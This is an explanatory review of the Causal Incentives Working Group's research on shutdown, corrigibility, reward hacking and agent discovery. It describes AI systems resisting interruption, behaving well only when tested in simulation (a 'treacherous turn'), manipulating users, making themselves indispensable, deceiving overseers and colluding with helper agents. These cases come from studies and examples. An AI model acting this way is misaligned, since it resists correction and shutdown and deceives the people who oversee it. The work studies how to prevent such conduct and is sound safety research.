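Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had proved part of this in 2016. They considered interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. They showed that Q-learning and a modified form of Sarsa ignore these interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt's result for Q-learning covers any modification, including those that depend on the agent's policy. Their framework also covers methods such as evolution strategies.

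It also shows that the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa depends on which next action goes into the target, not on whether the algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it evaluates the policy the agent is currently using. Jan Leike and colleagues had found the same difference in experiments in 2017, and suggested that it arose because Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. But virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, and it ignores modifications just as Q-learning does.

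The convergence proofs apply to agents that store a separate estimate for every combination of state and action and try each combination infinitely often. Interventions can prevent agents from trying some combinations by blocking actions altogether. Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable solution to converge on. In one small example, the supervisor overrides an action only if the agent is certain to choose it, so the action looks best only until the agent commits to it.

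### Tests in small environments

Langlois and Everitt designed an environment in which a supervisor tests the agent in simulation. The agent first chooses to work in simulation or in reality, and gets its choice 90% of the time. It can then complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent is in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

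They trained each method 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of a given method ended in the same policy. The expected rewards below follow from the rules of the environment:

| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
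| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well only in the simulation, but needed orders of magnitude more training to find this policy. Langlois and Everitt compare it to a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until it can safely stop. They suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their agents' behavior makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

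The other two environments were adapted from the 2017 experiments. In one, the agent must cross a grid to reach a goal, and a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping it on the way unless it first presses a button. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press the button, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not.

In the other environment, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but a random action then replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which had behaved well in the first environment, did badly here because they drank the whisky. The other two methods avoided it. An agent that ignores modifications to its actions will not resist a supervisor, but it also will not protect itself from damage.

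Designers can sometimes get both behaviours right by choosing what counts as a modification. If the agent records the action it chose, rather than the random action that replaced it, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the modification depends solely on the agent's action probabilities in the current state, so it does not work with a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

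These results match the predictions, but the evidence from the two grids is less consistent than that from the simulation test. Langlois and Everitt give the number of runs as 15 in one place and 10 in another. They also report that individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies in the off-switch grid, which they attribute to a fixed learning rate.

The theory also does not cover policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. Evolution strategies learned to prefer the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions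 and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt say it differs from all the methods they analysed, and leave explaining the result to future work.

Even so, the comparison addresses a problem in the earlier work on reward tampering, where a diagram of the objective could not distinguish two versions of a learning algorithm. The comparison uses a diagram for each method that shows what its update rule takes into account, so predictions can differ between methods even when the environment and reward are the same.

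### Shutdown games

An agent that leaves its off-switch alone can still do harm if nobody presses the switch when they should. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore added the human's interests to the diagram. They define a shutdown problem, which Carey calls a shutdown game in the abstract of his thesis, as a structural causal influence model that contains this path:

```
[D1] ---> (H) ---> [D2] ---> (S) ---> (U)
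```

D1 and D2 are the AI's decisions before and after the human's request H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. S is 0 if the AI and any agents it has created have shut down. U is the human's utility, with zero being a level the human considers neutral. The AI need not maximise U. Separating D2 from S allows for an AI that tries to obey but can't, perhaps because it earlier created a program that nobody can stop.

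One example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Half of its users value the conversation and half would be better off without it. Continuing is worth 1 to the first group and −1 to the second, and shutting down is worth 0 to both. Users ask the chatbot to shut down exactly when they should, unless it manipulates them, in which case they ask exactly when they shouldn't.

Carey and Everitt set three conditions on the AI's policy:

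- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requested shutdown, the AI would certainly shut down.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | i] < E[U_{S=0} | i], then H = 0. Here i is the information the human has, and U_{S=0} is their utility if the AI shuts down. The human requests shutdown whenever this information implies that it would be better.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down would not leave the human worse off than the neutral level.

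Vigilance is a property of the human, but the AI has to ensure it, for instance by not deceiving the human. Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable. All the chatbot policies below are cautious, since shutting down is always worth 0. Carey and Everitt discuss the policies in the first and last rows, and the other two rows follow from the same definitions.

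| Chatbot's policy | User's expected utility | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone, then obey | 0.5 | None |
| Manipulate the user, then obey | −0.5 | Vigilance |
| Leave the user alone, then never shut down | 0 | Obedience |
| Manipulate the user, then do the opposite of what they ask | 0.5 | Obedience |

Caution matters when an AI makes itself indispensable. Suppose an AI takes over a hospital's equipment and removes the manual controls. Leaving it running makes the hospital 5 units worse off than if the AI had done nothing, but shutting it down would make the hospital 10 units worse off. A vigilant manager therefore has no reason to request shutdown, and the hospital is harmed even though the AI would obey.

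### Why the conditions protect the human

Carey and Everitt prove that if a policy is shutdown instructable, then E[U] ≥ 0. Their proof divides the situations the human might observe into two groups.

In the first group, shutdown would be better for the human. A vigilant human requests it and an obedient AI complies, so the human gets the utility of shutdown. In the second group, letting the AI carry on is at least as good as shutdown, so the human gets at least that much whatever happens. Averaging over both groups gives

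E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

where the last step is the caution condition.

The guarantee concerns expected utility, so the human may still be unlucky on a particular occasion. It also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt mention an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm, a vigilant human can let the AI continue. The guarantee is weaker than the informal idea of a "corrigible" system that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015, which must not even try to manipulate its programmers. The weaker definition has the advantage that people can test it from the AI's behaviour, without knowing what the AI intends.

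The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the chatbot that does the opposite of what its users ask still works out what each user wants and shuts down when it should. Carey and Everitt call such a policy shutdown aligned, and prove that shutdown alignment and caution together also guarantee E[U] ≥ 0. Shutdown alignment is more practical when nobody can supervise the AI constantly, but it gives people less control. If a user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would give them a utility of −1, while shutting down would still give them 0.

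Alex Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible systems so that an AI will not get in the way if they change their minds. Carey and Everitt prove a version of this idea. They show that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, after any change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves the human vigilant, the human would do at least as well as under shutdown. The theorem requires obedience even to requests that the AI never expects to receive, because the human might start making them.

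### Judging the earlier proposals

Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the AI with extra reward for being shut down. If the AI expects a reward of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, it gets an extra 8 when the human requests shutdown. It then has no reason to prevent or provoke the request. But until the request comes, the AI plans as if it never will. It may therefore build an assistant program that keeps running after the AI itself shuts down, which violates obedience.

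Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) corrects this. The AI maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

where R_N is the reward for its normal task and R_S penalises it for failing to shut down. It has to prepare for both instructions, so it avoids building an assistant it can't stop. Its own influence on the instruction doesn't count, which makes this a path-specific objective with the human's request as the delicate variable.

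Neither method ensures that the human is vigilant. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the operator earns the AI extra reward even if the instruction stays the same. Both kinds of agent manipulate the operator, who then sometimes fails to request a shutdown they want. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the AI had shut down. As with the content recommender, this influence is a side effect, and indifference doesn't prevent side effects.

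In CIRL, the AI maximises the human's utility. The 2019 comparison reached no conclusion on whether such a system would let people switch it off, but Carey and Everitt prove that it is shutdown aligned under four assumptions: it knows the human's values by the time it must decide, it can control its own shutdown, it knows everything the human observed, and the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

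When these assumptions fail, a CIRL agent may override the human. In one example, an operator wants one of three actions, and manipulation makes them ask for the wrong one in a predictable way. An AI that thinks it knows how manipulation distorts the request can manipulate the operator, work out from the request which action they want, and get slightly more than 2/3. If it is wrong about the distortion, the operator gets −2/3. An AI that leaves the operator alone and does what they ask gets 2/3 whether or not it is right about the distortion.

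Carey and Everitt also propose a method of their own, which maximises any reward subject to the three conditions as constraints. The table shows how each proposal fares:

| Proposal | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only to requests that actually occur, and only if the AI's earlier actions left shutdown possible | Assumed | Assumed |
| Causal indifference | Ensured if any policy can obey | Assumed | Assumed |
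| CIRL | Can fail if the AI's model of the human is wrong | Not ensured | Not ensured |
| Constrained optimisation | Required | Required | Required |

The approach in the last row moves the difficulty into the constraints. To check vigilance and caution, the AI needs the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could simply tell the AI to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits to help the human stay vigilant, and penalising large or irreversible effects to encourage caution. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability one.

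Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but someone still has to define shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a simple robot, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and useless for one that has passed its work to other agents.

### Later uses of the conditions

Researchers outside the program have since measured other definitions against the three conditions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) requires only that an agent shut down eventually, and acknowledges that this permits temporary resistance, which shutdown instructability rules out. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops a common requirement that agents never cause their own shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. Carey and Everitt's conditions also allow this, since an AI may prompt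 its overseer to be vigilant.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) objects that the program's work on shutdown relies on an explicit account of human utility, which limits its practical use. He proposes an agent with five separate objectives, in descending order of weight: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He proves that such an agent always waits for the human's decision in a one-step game.

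Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, for example by deferring perfectly to a person who makes bad decisions, and that it can be beneficial without being corrigible. To show that his own agent benefits people, he uses Carey and Everitt's theorem and assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm. His design doesn't require giving the agent a complete account of human values, but the guarantee of benefit still depends on the human knowing when to shut the agent down.

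## The working group and its 2023 sequence

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Carey worked, Carey and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020 to study incentives with causal models and apply the results to AI safety. Other early members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto. The group had thirteen researchers by the time Carey and Everitt published their conditions for shutdown in 2023.

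The research was almost two years old by then. Everitt (2019) had presented the first two incentive concepts in a talk at Cambridge on 25 January, *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams*.

### Members, funding and present state

Carey was also a doctoral student in statistics at Oxford, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. Most later members were at universities too. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) listed all thirteen members in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a tutorial at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Five were at Oxford (Carey, James Fox, Lewis Hammond, David Hyland and Shreshth Malik), two at DeepMind (Everitt and Jonathan Richens) and two at Imperial College London (Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott). Sebastian Benthall was at New York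 University, Milad Kazemi at King's College London, Damiano Fornasiere at the University of Barcelona and Reuben Adams at University College London. Eric Langlois, the Toronto researcher who had co-written *Agent Incentives* and the work on interruption, was no longer listed.

Members also supervised students elsewhere. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, studied how goal-directed behaviour emerges over time in systems that contain learning agents. Everitt and Fox were two of Ånestrand's three supervisors. Fox had by then become research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI.

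Neither the founding announcement nor the group's website names a funder. Judging from the members' affiliations, their employers and universities probably paid for most of their time.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. The group had little visible connection with it by then, since the 2023 list gives Carey's affiliation as Oxford and doesn't mention the institute.

It is harder to tell how active the group has been since then. An April 2025 copy of the Causal Incentives Working Group's website still includes an invitation for researchers to contact Everitt about joining its meetings. It lists six papers from 2023, two from 2024 and none from 2025. But the list leaves out some work that uses the theory, such as *MONA*, which came out in 2025.

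| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Everitt and Hutter's causal graphs of training setups |
| 25 January 2019 | Everitt's talk at Cambridge |
| February 2019 | First CID paper |
| Later in 2019 | The comparison of safety frameworks |
| Late 2020 | Carey and Everitt found the working group |
| 18 March 2021 | First release of PyCID, the group's software library |
| 2021 | *Agent Incentives* |
| 2022 | *Discovering Agents* |
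| 21 July 2023 | Fifth post of *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* |
| 31 July 2023 | UAI tutorial |
| 19 September 2023 | PyCID version 0.8.2 |
| April 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |
| 2024 | Carey's doctoral thesis |
| 2025 | *MONA* |

### Shared tools

PyCID is a Python library for defining causal influence diagrams and computing their properties. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) explain in *PyCID* that existing Python libraries for Bayesian networks had no specific support for influence diagrams. They found two packages that connected Python to influence diagram software written in C++, but these were hard to install and did not cover causal or multi-agent diagrams.

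A user lists the arrows and says which nodes are decisions and utilities. For the sprinkler from the start of the program's notation, this takes a few lines:

```
import pycid

sprinkler = pycid.CID(
    [("S1", "A1"), ("S1", "S2"), ("A1", "S2"), ("S2", "R2")],
    decisions=["A1"],
    utilities=["R2"],
)
pycid.admits_voi_list(sprinkler, "A1")
```

The last line finds every variable that can have value of information for the decision A1, which here is only S1, the state of the ground. Similar commands apply the criteria for the other three incentive concepts. In the example of the university that predicts applicants' grades, a user can delete the arrow from high school to the prediction and check that no variable then has a response incentive.

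If the user also supplies probabilities, PyCID can compute the best policy, its expected utility, the effects of an intervention, and how much an observation is worth.

For diagrams with several agents, PyCID can find subgames and Nash equilibria, but its incentive functions work only for diagrams with a single decision. A user could therefore solve a small game between two debaters but could not use these functions to find each debater's incentives. Fox and colleagues nevertheless listed comparing AGI safety frameworks among the uses of incentive analysis, and they believed PyCID could advance such work.

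PyCID's code repository dates from February 2020, before the group existed, and had no new commits in the three months before August 2025, according to *pycid*, its record in the Ecosyste.ms index of open-source software. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page still offers version 0.8.2, from September 2023.

The group also made a LaTeX package for drawing influence diagrams. Everitt and colleagues announced it in their 2021 overview, along with a website for the group's papers and software.

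### The introduction and the tree of causality

The Causal Incentives Working Group's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* is a sequence of five posts from 2023, written for researchers from a range of backgrounds. In the introduction, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues argue that people need to understand agency to make advanced AI safe, and that causality is a good way to understand it. They use "agent" to mean a system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction.

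The working group gives three reasons why agency matters. First, artificial agents could be unusually dangerous, because gaining influence helps with many different goals. Unlike an asteroid, an agent with the wrong goals might also resist people's attempts to stop it. Second, people's own agency needs protection, for instance from recommender systems that distract them from their long-term goals. Third, artificial agents might eventually deserve moral consideration themselves.

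What Everitt and colleagues call the "tree of causality" connects the rest of the sequence. They start with influence and response, since people want agents to have good effects on the world and to respond properly to instructions. Other concepts also build on causality:

- A system is goal-directed if its goals cause its behaviour.
- An agent's intentions concern the reasons for its actions, which are among their causes.
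- Harm, manipulation and deception concern an agent's influence on someone's well-being, actions or beliefs.
- Fairness concerns how a decision responds to attributes such as gender or race.
- An agent with a causal model of its environment can adapt to changes in it much more easily.

The tutorial's version of the tree also includes blame, gratitude and decision theory. The tree gives these subjects a common vocabulary, but each needs its own definition, and the group published those definitions in separate papers.

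### Causality and agency

Hammond, Everitt and colleagues (2023), in *Causality*, the second post, claim that concepts such as intent, harm and manipulation cannot be understood without a causal model. They describe nine kinds of model, which differ in how many agents they contain and what questions they can answer:

| Questions the model can answer | No agent | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
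| What does one observation imply about another variable? | Joint probability distribution | Influence diagram | Multi-agent influence diagram |
| What would an intervention do? | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

Adding an agent complicates interventions, because the result can depend on whether the agent knows about the change. Suppose someone replaces a gardener's lawn with artificial turf. A gardener who learns this before setting the sprinkler will stop watering, but one who has already set it will water the turf. The post calls the first case a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention.

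A reader objected that the post ignores the observer, who has to divide the world into variables. He imagined a sprinkler that should water only when a violet cube is on the lawn. A person might mistake a cube painted with a mixture of red and blue for a violet one, but the sprinkler's sensor would not, so the grass would die. Everitt agreed that causal claims depend on the choice of variables, but argued that they become objective once everyone agrees how to measure and set each variable. He added that ordinary language has the same problem. Partly for this reason, he said, the group mostly used causality "as a descriptive language". The reply is sensible, but it means that a causal model cannot show whether an AI system divides the world up as its designers do.

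In *Agency from a causal perspective*, the third post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as the most important feature of an agent. An agent acts for reasons, so it would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. They represent this by adding a second node for each variable, which stands for the mechanism that determines it. If a gardener waters less after someone plants a grass that needs less water, an arrow runs from the grass's mechanism to the gardener's policy. A timer that waters at six every morning would keep the same schedule, so by this test it is not adapting.

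Agency also comes in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues discuss eight dimensions:

- how many options the agent has
- how much it influences the world
- how quickly it adapts
- how effectively it adapts
- how many changes in the environment it can adapt to
- how easily it can take on different goals
- how consistently it pursues a goal
- whether it tries to preserve itself

The Go program AlphaGo, for example, is more consistent than a person but has far fewer options. MacDermott and colleagues leave open whether one measure could combine these dimensions. They see a practical use for keeping the dimensions separate, because developers might be able to build useful systems that lack the more dangerous features of agency. Navigation systems, for instance, already pursue a goal without trying to preserve themselves.

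### Incentives and reward hacking

In the fourth post, Everitt and colleagues explain the four incentive concepts and argue that most incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. They also note that graphical analysis can show whether an agent might respond to something, but not whether it will respond appropriately. They hope later work will show how to design incentives for appropriate responses.

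Actor-critic systems have the same boundary problem as the Q-learner. In these systems, one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, but under the single-agent definition it has no such incentive. Everitt and colleagues use this case to argue for a theory of incentives among several agents.

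The fifth post returns to the comparison of safety proposals. Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, consider agents that learn from human feedback, such as a language model that writes summaries. A person may reward a summary that sounds credible but misses key points. The agent may also gain by influencing the person's preferences or mood. Ward and colleagues draw four remedies and check whether an instrumental control incentive on those preferences is still possible:

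| Remedy | What it adds | Incentives the diagram still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | A helper agent that advises the person on what feedback to give | Manipulating the person and deceiving the helper |
| Interpretability | Information about the network's internal workings | Manipulating the person and disguising the internal workings |
| Impact measure | A penalty for moving preferences away from a safe baseline | Influencing preferences, including keeping them from changing |
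| Path-specific objective | Reward based on the preferences of a hypothetical, uninfluenced user | None on the user's actual preferences |

The result for interpretability depends on what counts as the agent's decision. Ward and colleagues use the test from the third post to conclude that the decision is the network's internal workings, although its visible behaviour is the more natural choice. If a person rewarded different behaviour, training would produce a network with different internal workings, but behaviour would follow from them in the same way. Only the internal workings therefore adapt to the feedback. The agent can then influence an interpretation of them, and the diagram permits an incentive to falsify it.

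Ward and colleagues also raise the possibility of collusion in scalable oversight. The helper is supposed to criticise the learning agent, but both might do better by manipulating the person together. This could happen even if each considers only the current step, provided the helper reasons about which policy to have instead of which action to take. The helper might then recognise that its policy affects what the learning agent learns.

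The last two remedies are easy to confuse. Suppose a recommender's best article would get a user interested in baking. Under an impact measure, the recommender loses reward for changing the user's preferences, so it has a reason to withhold the article. Under a path-specific objective, the new interest does not affect the reward. However, the recommender then has no reason to prevent echo chambers, and Ward and colleagues suggest combining path-specific objectives with other remedies. But adding an impact measure would bring back some of the unwanted incentives.

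This post uses the diagrams more rigorously than the 2019 comparison did, because it applies a proven criterion to each proposal. But it overstates what the criterion proves. Ward and colleagues infer that an agent under scalable oversight "still has an incentive" to deceive the person, but a path in the diagram shows only that such an incentive is possible. A good helper might make deception so unlikely to succeed that the agent would have no incentive to try it, and the diagram would have the same arrows.

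### Topics without a post

The sequence page promises to cover six topics. Only three of them received a post:

| Announced topic | Post in the sequence | Part of the UAI tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Third | Yes |
| Incentives | Fourth | Yes |
| Misspecification | Fifth | Yes, mainly the manipulation of preferences |
| Generalisation | None | Yes |
| Fairness | None, only brief discussion in other posts | Yes |
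| Corrigibility | None | Yes, under the title "Human control" |

The fifth post ends by announcing another post on misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal even though its rewards were correct. When a reader later asked where it was, Everitt replied that it had "got stuck on the backburner" and that most of its content would come from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, which he and Richens published in 2024. He did not mention fairness or corrigibility.

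The group had material on all three of these topics, which Carey and colleagues taught at the UAI conference ten days after the fifth post. The part on human control presented the three conditions for shutdown. The part on generalisation presented a theorem from the forthcoming paper by Richens and Everitt.

The part on fairness distinguished between auditing a model and auditing the procedure that trains it. One can audit a finished model by choosing a measure of fairness and computing it, but auditing a training procedure requires knowing what kind of model it encourages. Carey and colleagues use response incentives to determine this. The slides already contained much of the missing material, so the most likely reason the posts are missing is that nobody found time to write them.

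### From comparing proposals to a theory of agency

The group's stated aims became broader between 2019 and 2023. In the 2019 comparison, Everitt and colleagues focused on frameworks instead of particular algorithms so that they could "draw broad lessons" about safety. In their 2021 overview, they hoped for "a precise and broadly applicable language" that would help researchers reason more clearly and build on one another's work. In the 2023 introduction, they wanted "a theory of agency" and invited others to help build "a formal theory of safe A(G)I based on causal foundations".

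The intended readers also changed. The 2019 paper was for people who study safety proposals. The 2023 introduction was written in the hope that a causal understanding of agency will help designers avoid risky kinds of agent and help regulators decide "what should count as sufficient evidence of safety".

Everitt and colleagues explain why agency matters but do not say that their aim has changed. They say that much of their recent work fits the new vision, and give papers on agents, games, incentives and path-specific objectives as examples. The 2019 comparison is not among them. On the group's website, it is the only paper with neither a description nor a note that a later paper has superseded it. The tutorial does include it in a closing chart, as one of several ways to get from a real system to a causal model. This is an early step in the chart, followed by predicting the agent's behaviour,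 judging whether that behaviour is ethical and designing better objectives.

One likely reason for the change is that the earlier work treated the agent as given. Modellers had to decide which nodes were decisions and utilities, and the Q-learning example showed that their choice could change the answer. The 2021 overview supports this explanation, since it lists "a clearer semantics for decision and utility nodes" among the group's plans. Growing public concern about AI may also have played a part. The introduction opens with the question of what makes a system safe enough to deploy, but does not connect it with any change in the group's direction.

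The broader aim also requires more of the theory. Researchers comparing proposals can stipulate what each agent wants and what it can affect, but a regulator judging a trained system would have to find these things out before relying on any conclusion from a diagram. The 2023 posts suggest experiments that could help, but do not offer a tested procedure.

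## Finding agents, goals and causal models in trained systems

For the 2019 comparison, Everitt and colleagues had to decide which parts of a system were agents, what their goals were and which causal arrows to draw. Members of the program have since tried to infer these things from the systems themselves. They have designed experiments to identify agents and their goals, proved theorems about what capable agents must have learned, and tested language models.

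### A test for agency

In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues turn the idea that agents adapt, from the working group's post on agency, into a formal definition and a set of experiments. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it stops the water well, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

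The smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it 30% of the time, so the mouse should go right. If someone moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the ice became slippery enough to make it slip 75% of the time.

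Kenton and colleagues represent these changes by giving each variable a second node, called its mechanism variable, as in the working group's post. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for its direction is the rule the mouse uses to choose one.

```
      .=========================================.
      v                                         |
(choice rule) <- - - - (slip chance)      (cheese odds)
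      |                      |                  |
      v                      v                  v
 [direction] ---------> (position) -------> <cheese>

===> the rule adapts for the sake of this variable
- -> the rule adapts only because of a later variable
---> other causal links
```

The double arrow is a terminal link. It shows that the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake, whereas its position matters only as a way to get the cheese. An experimenter can distinguish the two by cutting links and repeating the experiment:

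| Experiment | Does the mouse's rule change? |
|---|---|
| Move the cheese to the other side | Yes |
| Make the mouse slip most of the time | Yes |
| Make the mouse slip most of the time, when its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese | No |
| Move the cheese, when the mouse's direction no longer affects its position | No |

For a larger system, the procedure is:

1. Change one variable or mechanism at a time, hold all the others fixed, and draw an arrow to anything that responds.
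2. Repeat the experiments on the mechanisms with downstream links cut, to find which arrows are terminal.
3. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if one leads out of its mechanism.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and always break ties in the same way. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents must be able to learn about these changes. To measure a mechanism, the experimenter must also observe many rounds after learning has settled. Such experiments are feasible in a simulation, but with a real content recommender they would require changing how people form their opinions.

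Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether one includes the process that made it. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, reinforcement learning would produce a different policy in a different environment, so the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't. Language models are harder to classify because a model with frozen weights may still behave differently when its prompt describes a change in what its actions will do.

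### Checking the earlier diagrams

Kenton and colleagues used their method to check diagrams the program had already published. One of these shows a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, which has no instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinions.

However, developers commonly train a click model on data from past users. If people reacted differently to recommended posts, the data would change, and so would the click model and the recommender's policy. The recommender would therefore adapt to how its posts influence people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. Unlike the original diagram, the diagram with mechanisms shows that the click model was trained this way, using an arrow from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks.

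"Discovering Agents" concludes that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when decisions are the only variables whose mechanisms depend on other mechanisms. The proofs of the graphical criteria still hold for a model with fixed functions. But applying the criteria to a reward learned from people's behaviour requires knowing how developers trained it.

The method also clarifies Christiano's problem of where an agent begins and ends. In an actor-critic system, it finds two agents. The actor's goal is a high score from the critic, and the critic's goal is to match its scores to the actual reward. A coarser model of the same system has one agent, with an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate, and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller includes. For example, if the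 modeller omits a utility, the method labels that utility's direct causes as utilities instead. The experiments can therefore replace guesses about arrows and goals, but the modeller still has to choose the variables.

The method fails on CIRL, one of the frameworks in the 2019 comparison. The human and the robot share a utility, so terminal links connect all their decisions and the method treats them as a single agent. This loses the framework's central feature, the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this with a different rule for grouping decisions.

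In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Everitt add the more basic objection that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw a situation like the mouse's with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the version with them, although both describe essentially the same causal model. They also object that the method is theoretical and that nobody can apply it in practice. MacDermott and Everitt had co-written the paper they were criticising. The 2024 paper's replacement uses ordinary causal graphs without mechanism variables.

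### What a robust agent must know

Even after identifying the agents, a modeller needs the arrows between the other variables. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue that people could get these from the agent itself, if it is capable enough. They measure an agent's performance by its regret:

δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent has low regret, at most δ, after each of a large set of changes to its environment, its policies determine an approximate causal model of that environment. The model is exact if the agent is optimal. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, the paper proves that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

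The changes are interventions that fix or shift the value of a variable, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms.

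The proof uses the agent's decisions as measurements. An experimenter who knows the utility function mixes two interventions and looks for the mixture at which the agent switches from one decision to another. For example, suppose an agent forecasts whether the grass will be healthy this evening and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The experimenter wants to know p, the probability that watered grass is healthy. A gardener waters the grass with probability q and otherwise replaces it with dead turf. The agent knows q.

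The grass will then be healthy with probability qp, so the agent should forecast healthy grass only if qp is more than 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.625, then

p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

The experimenter can do the same for grass that the gardener deliberately leaves dry, using healthy turf as the alternative. If dry grass is healthy with probability p′, the agent switches when q(1 − p′) = 0.5. A switch at about q = 0.71 means p′ = 0.3. The probability for watered grass was 0.8, so watering affects the grass, and the diagram needs an arrow from watering to grass. The experimenter can work backwards from the utility in this way to recover every variable that affects it and all the arrows between them.

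The theorem has exceptions, such as a variable whose effects on expected utility cancel, but Richens and Everitt prove that almost no environments are like this. They also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two binary hidden variables. It recovered the causal model from the agent's policies, and its accuracy depended on the agent's regret.

Other researchers had doubted that causal definitions of harm, fairness and incentives would be practical, because causal models are hard to learn. Richens and Everitt reply that sufficiently capable agents must have learned such models already, and that people can extract them.

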